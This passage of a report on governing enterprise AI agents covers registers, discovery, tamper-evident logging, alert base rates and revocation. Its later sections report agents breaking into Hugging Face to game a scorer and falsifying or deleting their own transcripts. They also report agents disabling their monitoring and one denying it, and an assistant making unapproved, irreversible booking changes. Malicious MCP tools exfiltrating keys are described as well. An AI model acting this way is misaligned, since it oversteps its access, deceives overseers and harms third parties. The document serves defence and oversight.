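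The number of proposals is itself a difficulty. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards provide the actor field but no consistent way to use it across token types. They also lack a way to mark whether an actor is an agent or some other program, and a way for servers to announce what they support. Two products can therefore follow the standards and still fail to recognise each other's delegation. A company that buys its agents and its identity system from different vendors should test a complete delegation chain before relying on it.

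Companies also have to decide which other companies' signatures to trust. If the paper supplier's agent presents a token signed by the supplier's server, the accounts department needs some reason to believe that the server is genuine. According to the OpenID Foundation's group, companies currently exchange keys by hand and keep their own lists of approved partners. The group recommends OpenID Federation, the foundation's own standard, in which each organisation publishes signed information about itself and a body that both sides trust vouches for it, directly or through others. Some such arrangement seems necessary, because manual lists become unmanageable once a company deals with hundreds of outside agents.

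Flanagan has a different objection, that long, detailed chains expose the person who made the original request. Someone might ask an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that sees only a few searches learns little about that person. But if the full request travels along the chain with a stable identifier for the user, the services involved could piece together all of it.

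Much of this exposure is avoidable because a service often needs proof of authority rather than a name. The airline has to know that the agent may spend £300, and a token can prove this without identifying who gave permission. Login providers can already give each service a different pseudonym for the same user and still trace the user if there is a dispute. In the case of the invoice agent, the company knows the clerk's name, but the bank and the supplier may not need it.

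### Credentials that nobody meant to give the agent

A company can do all this correctly and still leave a powerful key in a file that the agent can read. NIST warns about such stray credentials even for agents with strictly limited authorisation, and its warning includes orphaned credentials, which are still valid but no longer used. An agent may try one without any prompting from an attacker if its own token doesn't allow the task and a key in a nearby folder does.

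Attackers look for the same keys. The OpenID Foundation's group cites demonstrations by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which malicious MCP tools got the popular desktop programs Claude Desktop and Cursor to send out configuration files and the private keys for logging in to remote machines.

Before connecting an agent, a company should search the places the agent can read, including configuration files, logs and old scripts, and cancel any keys found there. Deleting a file that contains a key isn't enough, because the key would still work and copies may exist elsewhere. The agent should also run somewhere that doesn't contain a developer's personal files. A tester can then plant a fake key that raises an alarm when anyone tries it, and give the agent a task that its own permissions don't allow it to finish.

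## 2026: finding the agents in use and keeping a register of them

Separate identities, short-lived tokens and limits on tools protect a company only if its agents use them. An employee who installs an agent and gives it their own password bypasses all three, and the security team may never learn that the agent exists.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners took up this problem in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which they released on 1 May 2026. The partners were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which announced the guidance that day (CISA (2026)), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They sort the risks of agents into five categories:

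- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the builders add unvetted components, or check permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** an agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted. One told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart.
- **Structure:** a fault in one agent or tool spreads to those connected to it.
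- **Accountability:** so many agents contribute to a decision that nobody can tell which one caused an error.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider first whether they could simplify or drop the task. This advice makes most sense as a starting point rather than a permanent limit, because the agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access in stages and describe how people should approve its high-stakes actions. An invoice agent could begin by matching invoices to orders while the clerk still pays the suppliers.

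### What the agencies want from a register

An agent register is the authoritative list of an organisation's approved agents, with their owners, identities and permissions. The agencies want organisations to do three things with it.

Organisations should bind each identity to approved roles. If the invoice agent's key is used to request payroll data, the payroll system should refuse, even though the key is genuine. Organisations should also compare the register periodically with the agents actually running, though the agencies don't suggest how often, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't listed.

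That last rule works well for agents with their own keys, because the authorisation server can look up each key before it issues a token. It doesn't stop an agent that signs in as the clerk, because the server finds a valid employee and lets the agent through. The company has to find such agents some other way, and the agencies don't specify how.

### Where to look

Sign-in records are a good place to start looking for agents. When an employee clicks "allow" to connect an outside assistant to their mailbox, the company's identity system records the OAuth grant, including the assistant, the employee and the scope of the access. An administrator can list these grants to see what each assistant can reach. The list omits agents that use an employee's password or an API key, and agents that only work with files on a laptop. A grant to read the company's code on GitHub may appear only in GitHub's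 records. Grants also stay on the list after employees stop using an assistant, so some will belong to assistants that people tried once.

Cloud platforms and business software can list the agents that customers have built on them. Microsoft has one inventory for agents from its own Copilot Studio and Foundry, from some other companies' clouds and from employees' computers. These lists usually give reliable details of an agent's configuration, but only for the platforms they support.

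Network traffic shows more of a company's AI use, but in less detail. A company's web proxy can compare outgoing connections with a catalogue of AI services. Canale and Soulis (2026) note in *Detecting Shadow AI* that Microsoft's product can discover only the applications in its catalogue, which lists more than 31,000 of all kinds. A proxy also doesn't show which program opened a connection, so an approved assistant and a home-made script look identical if they call the same model provider. It misses models that run on the laptop itself, as well as laptops outside the office unless they run the proxy's software. Researchers can sometimes identify an agent from the size and timing of its encrypted messages, but this requires equipment on the network path and doesn't reveal the user.

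Scans of computers find installed programs and the files in which agents keep their settings, such as lists of MCP servers. These files show that somebody set up an agent, even if it isn't running. Some of the files are in code repositories, where a search can also find programs that call a model's API. A repository search misses scripts that nobody has uploaded and can't show whether the code is in use. Old settings can also mislead. Three AI tools left folders on Canale's workstation after he uninstalled them.

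Purchasing records show subscriptions, API bills and expense claims, and often identify the department responsible. They don't include free tools or agents that come with software the company already has. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 70% of those using AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer.

A company can also search from outside for servers it has exposed by accident. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched for MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 using eleven sources, including certificate records, software registries and internet-wide scanners. No source was adequate alone, and no internal method is either.

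### Agents on employees' computers

Agents that run under an employee's account are the hardest to find. NIST warns that they make it difficult to keep a central record of agent identities.

Such agents are hard to recognise by behaviour alone. An agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so do developers' ordinary tools. Canale and Soulis describe "behavioural twins", two copies of a program that differ only in the service they contact, which is a language model for one and something like a software library for the other. A detector that ignores the identity of the service has to flag both or neither.

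Canale and Soulis compared three simple rules for detecting agents with their own program, Agent Detector, which looks for a connection to a known model service and combines it with other evidence, such as commands and settings. They ran the test on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, three of which were twins of agents. The agents contacted real model services, mostly with an invalid key, and ran harmless commands. The table gives the majority result of five runs with an ordinary user's rights.

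| Method | Agents found, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Script or similar program that has a secure connection and runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Any program that has a secure connection and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score makes the program look better than it is, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same tests, and they scanned within seconds of each agent's start. Many model services share internet addresses with unrelated sites, so the program identifies the services from the computer's temporary record of recently looked-up names. In a separate experiment, none of these connections could be identified after five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open all day. Anthropic avoids this problem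 by publishing addresses reserved for its API.

Agent Detector also missed an agent inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

Commercial products are narrower. On the day the agencies released their guidance, Microsoft (2026) announced that its security software would find and manage agents on Windows computers. Microsoft began with OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines, and planned to add others such as Claude Code. In June, Miller (2026) reported in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that the features were still in preview and would need a particular licence. According to Microsoft's *Discover local AI agents*, the discovery feature doesn't raise alerts and covers only supported agents on enrolled devices, so it would miss a script that an accountant had written.

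Canale and Soulis chose not to block the agents they find, because blocking without visibility pushes people towards channels that are harder to see. Their program shows the employee a notice to acknowledge. A company could add a link to a short registration form, since the employee already knows what the agent does and why.

### Asking agents to identify themselves

Much of this searching would be unnecessary if agents identified themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) proposed agent identifiers, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could be as simple as a line in each web request stating that an agent sent it. Developers would have to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it names a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. The identifier could also link to an "agent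 card" describing the underlying model, the agent's tools and goals, and the people responsible for it.

In June 2024, Chan proposed IDs for individual instances of AI systems, such as one chat session, in *IDs for AI Systems*. Chan compared them to aircraft IDs, which identify one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of the same type. In October 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* called on governments to support standards for agent identifiers.

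Few developers have adopted the idea. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agent products. Seven publish stable identifying text and internet addresses that a website can check. Six present their traffic as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that a website can verify where they came from.

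Identifiers also have limits that wider adoption wouldn't remove. Chan and colleagues point out that people can run downloadable models on their own hardware, outside the control of any company that would attach an identifier. They also warn that detailed information about agents can amount to surveillance of the people using them. That risk is a reason for a company's register to record what an agent may do, but not the content of employees' conversations.

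### What a register entry contains

The agent card is a useful model for a register entry, though a company also needs fields for managing the agent over time. An entry for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's name and the name on its certificate | Services can refuse unlisted agents |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with a named deputy | Someone answers for the agent and approves changes |
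| Purpose | Pay approved suppliers' invoices that match an order | Reviewers can judge whether its permissions are excessive |
| Users | Accounts clerks | Services can reject requests on anyone else's behalf |
| Model and harness | Provider and exact versions | Staff can find every agent affected by a flaw |
| Location | Finance department's servers | A copy anywhere else is suspicious |
| Tools and limits | Read one mailbox and the order database; pay up to £5,000 | Staff can compare these with its actual access |
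| Credentials | Where each is stored, what it opens and when it expires, but never the secret itself | Staff can revoke all of them quickly |
| Sub-agents | Up to three at once, for reading invoices only, ten minutes each | Staff can recognise sub-agents that break the rules |
| Next review | 1 March 2027 | Permissions don't go unexamined for years |
| Retirement | 30 November 2027, unless the owner renews it | Forgotten agents stop by default |

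The owner should be a person in a specific post. If the entry names only a department, nobody in particular will notice when the agent is no longer needed.

Public documentation may not be enough to complete the register entry for a bought-in product. Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 45 fields for each of their 30 products, or 1,350 in total, and found nothing for 227. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety fields. A buyer should get the missing details from the vendor before signing.

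### Retiring an agent

An agent that nobody uses can still hold a working key to the bank, so deleting its register entry is not enough. The owner and the security team would have to go through several steps:

1. Turn off the schedules and events that start the agent, and stop any copies still running.
2. Revoke its certificates, tokens and API keys, and withdraw the OAuth grants that employees gave it.
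3. Remove its account, its settings files and any MCP servers that only it used.
4. Find the people and agents that relied on its output and make other arrangements for them.
5. Mark the entry as retired and keep it, so that investigators can interpret old logs and recognise the agent if a copy reappears.

Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show why retirement matters more when software can create software. Let X be the number of unapproved scripts, automations and similar items in a company in month t, and A the number of employees using unapproved agents. Then

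X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρ A(t)

Here δ is the share of items that disappear each month, φ is the share that are agents, σ is the number of new items each agent creates per month, and ρ is the number each employee adds with an agent's help. If σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents.

Suppose σφ is 0.10, so that every 100 items produce ten more each month. If the company removes five in every 100 each month, the total grows by at least 5% a month and doubles in 14 months or less. If it removes 15 and each employee adds half an item a month, the total levels off at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 items per employee. These values are illustrative, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ. The model shows that the company can't get back to a small number just by retiring items while employees keep adding them at the same rate, so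 it also has to make new ones harder to create or offer approved alternatives.

### Comparing the register with the agents in use

Suppose the company's register has 80 entries and the company's searches produce 140 findings. One assistant can appear as an OAuth grant, a network connection and a settings file, so staff combine the duplicates and get 95 distinct agents. They then match these agents to the register entries by certificate name, account and location.

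| Group | Number | What staff find | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 62 | 56 fit their entries; 6 have tools the entry doesn't mention | Remove the extra tools or approve them |
| Registered but not running | 80 − 62 = 18 | 9 run only at month-end; 5 are abandoned; 4 are on computers the scan didn't reach | Keep the 9, retire the 5, extend the scan to the 4 |
| Running but not registered | 95 − 62 = 33 | 21 coding assistants; 7 agents in business software; 3 home-made scripts; 2 test copies of the invoice agent | Stop the test copies first, then review the rest |

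The register covers 62 of the 95 agents found, or 65%, but that percentage is a poor measure of safety. The two test copies, if they have real payment credentials, could be more dangerous than the 21 coding assistants. The percentage can also fall when the company improves its searches and finds agents it had missed.

An organisation that finds an unregistered agent may want to keep it. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 unofficial IT systems that organisations had discovered. The organisations phased out some of the systems, replaced others, and kept the rest, managed by either the IT department or the business unit.

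Software can do part of the comparison. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a program that regularly reads the technical records AI systems send to monitoring services. When it finds a system missing from the register, it creates an entry marked "pending review" and asks an administrator to assign an owner and a risk level. It also records every search, including those that find nothing, and an auditor can check these records. The program will miss any agent that sends no records to those services. The company must make sure that a pending entry doesn't count as approval, or the rule on unlisted agents could stop applying to an unknown agent once the program adds it to the register.

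Padilla's scans show how quickly such a list can go out of date. He confirmed 464 MCP servers on 21 July and only 296 on 24 July. Of the first group, 193 were gone, and 25 servers appeared only in the second scan. He takes the losses as evidence of short-lived deployments. But the confirmed total had more than tripled in the three days before 21 July, while candidate addresses rose by only 13%, so some of the change may have come from the scanning. A company should therefore check that an agent missing from a scan has really gone before closing its entry.

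### Agents that last minutes or create others

An hourly scan has a 1 in 12 chance of catching an agent that runs for five minutes. If the agent runs 12 times a day at random moments, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (11/12)¹², or about 65%. If the agent and the scan both run on fixed schedules, the scan may miss the agent every day.

Canale and Soulis found that scans can miss an agent that opens and closes its connection at regular intervals. They detected the agent in three of five test runs as an ordinary user and in none of five as an administrator, and traced the difference to timing. When they scanned at random intervals instead, they detected it in 15 of 40 scans. Companies should therefore vary their scanning times. Continuously recording new programs and connections would catch short-lived agents more reliably, but would produce much more data to store and search.

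Short-lived agents also don't fit a register with one hand-written entry per agent. Each type of agent should have one permanent entry, and the system that issues credentials should add a temporary record for each running copy. The same system can record each sub-agent with its parent, task and expiry time. Staff can then reconcile the register by checking that every temporary record leads back to an approved entry. If the invoice agent is allowed three sub-agents and has 40, staff should investigate.

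This fails when an agent starts another without requesting a credential, such as by launching a second coding assistant on the same laptop. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still warn that operators may not see it happen.

The operating system's record of which program started which can help link an MCP server to the agent that started it. Canale and Soulis were using an AI coding agent to run their experiment, and their detector correctly attributed a test MCP server to it. To keep the agent out of their results, they started later tests through a small program that exited immediately, which broke the link. An ordinary agent could break the link the same way, even if no one meant to hide anything.

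### Measurements of agents in use

Nobody has a good count of the agents in organisations. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of deployed agents, listed by product. Staufer and colleagues narrowed the 2025 edition to 30 general-purpose products that have a large public following or come from a major developer. The index can help buyers compare vendors, but it doesn't record how many copies of each product are running, and it leaves out companies' internal agents.

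Scans of MCP servers measure real deployments of the tools that agents call, but not of the agents themselves. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 28,715 internet addresses and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. In a random selection of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

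Padilla reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, but that figure includes servers protected by a fixed token or an API key. In his scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, exposed tools without requiring any credential. Counted the same way as Padilla's 91.8%, 70% of the servers studied by Zhou and colleagues lacked OAuth. The two studies found their servers in different ways, and neither covers servers inside company networks.

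Surveys give a closer view of what happens inside organisations, but most cover AI in general. Staufer and colleagues cite the first survey below, and Canale and Soulis cite the others.

| Source | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, a consultancy, 2025 | 1,993 companies | Respondents whose organisations were "at least experimenting" with AI agents | 62% |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 31,000 people | AI users who bring their own AI tools to work | 78% |
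| Global study, 2025 | 48,000 people | Employees who admitted using AI in ways that break their employer's policies | 44% |
| IBM, 2025 | Organisations that had suffered a breach | Organisations with policies to manage AI or detect unapproved AI | 37% |
| Seller of AI discovery software | Nearly 10,000 developer environments | Developers with at least one MCP server installed | 50.8% |

McKinsey's wording counts a company with one trial agent the same as one with hundreds. Staufer and colleagues caution that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. The 78% in the Microsoft and LinkedIn survey is a share of AI users, who made up 75% of the knowledge workers surveyed, so it represents about 59% of everyone surveyed. Most of those users were probably using chatbots in 2024. IBM's sample provides little information about organisations that had no breach.

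The discovery company also reports that security teams know of roughly a third of the AI in their organisations. This may overstate how much AI goes undetected, because the figure comes from the company's own customers, who may have bought the product because they suspected a problem. The company also benefits if other organisations worry about undetected AI. Employees' own answers probably understate AI use, since 61% of those in the global study had avoided revealing that they used it.

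## Mid to late 2026: recording, watching and stopping agent actions

A register lists the agents a company has approved and what each may do, but not what they have done. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, staff need records that explain why, and a way to stop the agent before it makes another payment. Incidents that came to light in the second half of 2026, three of them involving OpenAI's agents, showed how easily both can fail.

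### What a log entry contains

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend logging much more than prompts and answers. They want a record of each tool call and what it returned, changes in identity and privilege, and messages between agents. They also point out that the same prompt can lead an agent to act differently on another occasion. An investigator therefore can't find out what happened by running the task again, and each entry has to contain enough to reconstruct the action. For the payment to the paper supplier, it might look like this:

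| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 10:14:07 UTC |
| Task | Number 7702, step 4 |
| Agent | Invoice agent, running copy 17, with the versions of its model and harness |
| User | Accounts clerk, staff number 2218 |
| Delegation chain | Clerk 2218 → invoice agent, copy 17; no sub-agents |
| Tool | Payment tool, version 3.2, on the bank's MCP server |
| Arguments | Pay £1,840 to the paper supplier, account ending 4471, for invoice 0932 |
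| Data source | Account number from the supplier register; amount from the order database; invoice number from the supplier's email |
| Policy decision | Allowed by rule 12, version 5: approved supplier, amount matches order |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment, reference P-55190 |

The data source is the most useful detail for telling an honest payment from a fraudulent one, because the agent, user, tool and result could all look the same if an outsider's email had supplied the account number. Somebody may also have changed the rule since the payment. Without the rule's version, an investigator might test the payment against today's rule and wrongly conclude that the check failed.

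The harness should write part of the entry before it sends the call and the rest after the result comes back. If it crashes in between, staff will find a request with no result and can ask the bank whether the payment went through. The harness should also log the calls it refuses. An agent that tries a dozen forbidden tools in a minute may be following an attacker's instructions, even though it has done no damage yet. The six agencies include such refusals among the incidents that staff should review first.

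At 2 kilobytes an entry, a log of 100,000 calls a day grows by 200 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Including 100 kilobytes of the preceding conversation in each entry would bring the total to about 3.7 terabytes a year, most of it repetition. Storing each email or document once and having the entries refer to it is better. The log should never contain working passwords or tokens.

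### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake, and so can an attacker who controls the agent. An agent can also delete its log by accident, for example if someone tells it to free up disk space and it removes the largest old files. The six agencies therefore advise running agents in isolated environments without write access to logs.

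Agents have already tried to falsify their records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers study the agents' transcripts, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they worked on ways to alter or delete them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated were false in places, though only on a small scale. Those passages would have misled an investigator about which commands the agents had run.

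For the invoice agent, the harness or a gateway should write the log and send each entry straight to a separate system. The logging account on that system should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the people who manage the agent shouldn't manage the log.

A hash chain makes later tampering visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The log system stores a fingerprint with each entry eₙ, calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint:

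hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone with full control of the log system could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place that person can't reach. The chain can't reveal an action that nobody logged.

To find missing entries, a company needs a second record from a different source. If the harness logged 212 payments yesterday and the bank made 214, two payments bypassed the harness or its log. The six agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

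### Misuse in a log of valid actions

An accurate log can still make misuse look normal. In the agencies' procurement scenario, each entry correctly records that a check passed, but it doesn't show whether the company owed the money.

Suppose the log has four payments of £4,900 to one approved supplier on the same day. Each is below the agent's £5,000 limit and has the policy decision "allowed". The supplier may have delivered four pallets of paper, or someone may have split a fraudulent £19,600 invoice into four. Staff can find out which by comparing the payments with the warehouse's delivery records, which the agent can't edit.

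The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. The six agencies want monitoring to flag when an agent's actions differ from its stated intentions. This can catch an agent that says it is checking an invoice and then changes a supplier's bank details. But an agent that has mistaken an attacker's false invoice for a real one will describe the payment as routine, so its words and actions will match.

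### Rules and baselines

Nobody can read 100,000 entries a day, so software has to choose which ones people see. The simplest method is a rule that raises an alert when a specified condition occurs. For the invoice agent, the company could set an alert for any attempt to change the log, any payment whose account number came from an email, and any fourth sub-agent if the limit in the register is three. Staff can see at once why such an alert went off. Rules produce few false alarms if the condition never occurs in legitimate work, but they catch only what somebody thought of in advance.

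A behavioural baseline describes what an agent normally does and flags departures from it. Suppose the invoice agent makes an average of 100 payments a day, with a standard deviation of 8, which measures how much the number usually varies. On a day with 148 payments, the departure is

z = (148 − 100) ÷ 8 = 6 standard deviations

That is far outside the usual range, and the company can notice it without knowing what went wrong. But it may just be the last day of the month, when every supplier sends an invoice. A good baseline therefore compares each month-end with earlier ones, and staff have to rebuild it when the agent gets a new model or task.

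Baselines are poor at detecting slow change. If payments rise by 1% a day, they double in about 70 days, but a baseline recalculated from recent activity rises with them. A fixed limit on the daily total would catch this. The six agencies also warn that software that looks for unusual behaviour can miss someone using a stolen agent identity, because it treats the identity's ordinary activity as safe.

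Testing won't fully show how well either method works. Models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so a monitor that did well in trials may miss what they do in real work.

### Ten harmful calls among 100,000

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. The detector catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

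- True alerts: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- False alerts: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At five minutes each, the alerts would take 84 hours to review, a full day's work for more than ten people. Reviewers would probably start closing alerts unread long before they finished, as users do when they get too many approval requests.

In general, if p is the share of calls that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

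pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Since p is tiny here, reducing f helps far more than raising d:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

A seller could truthfully call the first detector 99% accurate, because it classifies 98,999 of the 100,000 calls correctly. A program that never raised an alert would score 99.99%. Buyers should instead ask for the false alarm rate on their own agents' traffic and multiply it by the number of calls they expect.

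Checking only the calls that could do serious damage would reduce false alarms. If 2,000 of the daily calls move money or send data out, and 8 of the 10 harmful calls are among them, the original detector would raise about 7 true alerts and 20 false ones. Two people could review those in a morning, but the other two harmful calls would go unchecked.

The company can also judge whole tasks. If all ten harmful calls belong to one task, the company only has to catch one of them to find the rest. A stricter detector that catches each call half the time would catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, if its chance of catching each call were independent of the others. In practice, a disguise that hides one call will often hide the others too, so the real figure would be lower.

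Agents can also do damage before anyone reads an alert, and the six agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. With a 1% false alarm rate, stopping the agent at every alert would mean a thousand interruptions a day. It makes more sense to stop it automatically only for conditions that legitimate work never produces, such as an attempt to alter the log. If a payment is merely unusual, the harness can hold that call and let the others continue.

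### Stopping an agent

Once staff decide that the invoice agent has gone wrong, the order of their steps matters:

1. **Pause it.** The harness stops sending tool calls, and staff turn off the schedules that would start new copies. They save the agent's memory and conversation for investigators. Typing "stop" to the model isn't enough, because the model may carry on.
2. **Revoke its tokens.** The authorisation server cancels the agent's tokens and refuses to issue more. Some services may accept old tokens until they expire, so the bank should also block the agent's identity.
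3. **End its sub-agents.** A sub-agent may have its own token and keep working after its parent has stopped. Staff use the temporary records in the register to find each one and cancel its access too. Revoking the parent's access first keeps it from creating replacements while they look.
4. **Undo what they can.** They go through the log, reverse what is reversible and list what isn't.
5. **Notify those affected.** These might include the clerk, the supplier, the bank, a regulator and anyone whose data the agent exposed.

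If the attacker may control the harness, staff should start with the second step, because they can't rely on the harness to pause anything.

Revocation is quick only if staff know which credentials the agent has and nothing else depends on them. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added controls on this to its Information Security Manual. It recommends short-lived credentials over long-lived ones, central management of any that don't change, and separate credentials for each application and for testing and live use. If the invoice agent shares a key with the payroll system, cancelling the key could stop everyone's wages, so the person responsible will hesitate.

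Undoing an action is often harder than stopping the agent:

| What the agent did | What staff can do |
|---|---|
| Changed a supplier's record | Restore the earlier version, then check payments made since |
| Scheduled a payment | Cancel it before the bank sends it |
| Completed a payment | Ask the bank or recipient to return it |
| Emailed a contract to an outsider | Ask the recipient to delete it, and assume that copies exist |

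Small tasks can also have irreversible effects. On 10 August, ABC News reported that a person's AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) adds that the assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the case as an example of an agent doing what its user asked in a way the user never approved. The customer who lost the place had no connection with the agent, and the gym could help only if it had its own record of who had been on the list.

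The six agencies want organisations to classify actions by how reversible they are before deployment, so that irreversible ones can wait for human approval. They also want organisations to be able to restore an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. Until investigators know the cause, though, it is probably safest for the clerk to take over the invoice agent's work.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

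The Hugging Face break-in tested almost all of these controls. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability to find and exploit security flaws. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were using an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

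In a notice on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described the attack as an attempt to obtain the benchmark's solution. METR concluded a month later that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

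OpenAI had earlier chances to stop them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a talk by OpenAI. According to that summary, agents began leaving one another messages in May, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage in a shared internal system. OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had used. Four days later, other agents had a new message board. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

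The response on 4 July dealt with the credentials and the flaw, but OpenAI kept starting agents with access to the same system and, in many cases, with tasks they couldn't complete. Within hours of the new board's first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. A rule would have suited this case better than a baseline, since agents that are supposed to be isolated have no legitimate reason to exchange messages. But someone still had to recognise those messages within the ordinary traffic of a system the agents were allowed to use.

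Revocation also helped OpenAI learn of its role in the attack on Hugging Face. After an internal investigation, the company asked for certain credentials to be cancelled. According to Willison, it then heard that somebody had already cancelled them because they had been used in the attack. OpenAI had records of its agents misbehaving and Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, but nobody had connected the two before this request.

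In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" (ABC13 Houston, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, 2026). By late August, the company was calling it a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, 2026). In its technical report, OpenAI states that the models' actions were unintended and that the safeguards in its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. METR didn't check the report's claims. If the claim about safeguards is right, OpenAI ran some of its most capable agents without the monitoring it gives its customers' agents.

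OpenAI plans tighter network and access controls, more alerts, a central incident-handling process, and monitoring of the reasoning its models write as they work. METR's outside investigation suggests that reading so much material won't be easy. It had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The data also missed a small part of the activity of the agents it was investigating, and METR had to reconstruct message times.

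California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month.

METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more across all major AI companies.

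### Late notice, weakened monitoring and a hijacked tool

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The Department of Home Affairs then issued a mandatory direction to government bodies, according to GovTech Review.

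The case is mainly relevant to the last step in stopping an agent, notifying those affected. For about three months, the people responsible for the portal couldn't look for damage or close the way in. A company should decide in advance who is responsible for notification and how soon it must happen, since the staff who discover a breach are usually busy containing it and may not yet know how serious it is. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

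On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026), the company said the behaviour might be "benign", the result of agents being too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

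The important control here is denying the agent's account permission to change the agent's monitoring, which works whatever the explanation. A misunderstood instruction then produces a refused call and an alert. The false denial is a good reason to check an agent's description of its own actions against an independent log before accepting it.

Outside attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and was the only new element of the theft, since the other steps needed no AI.

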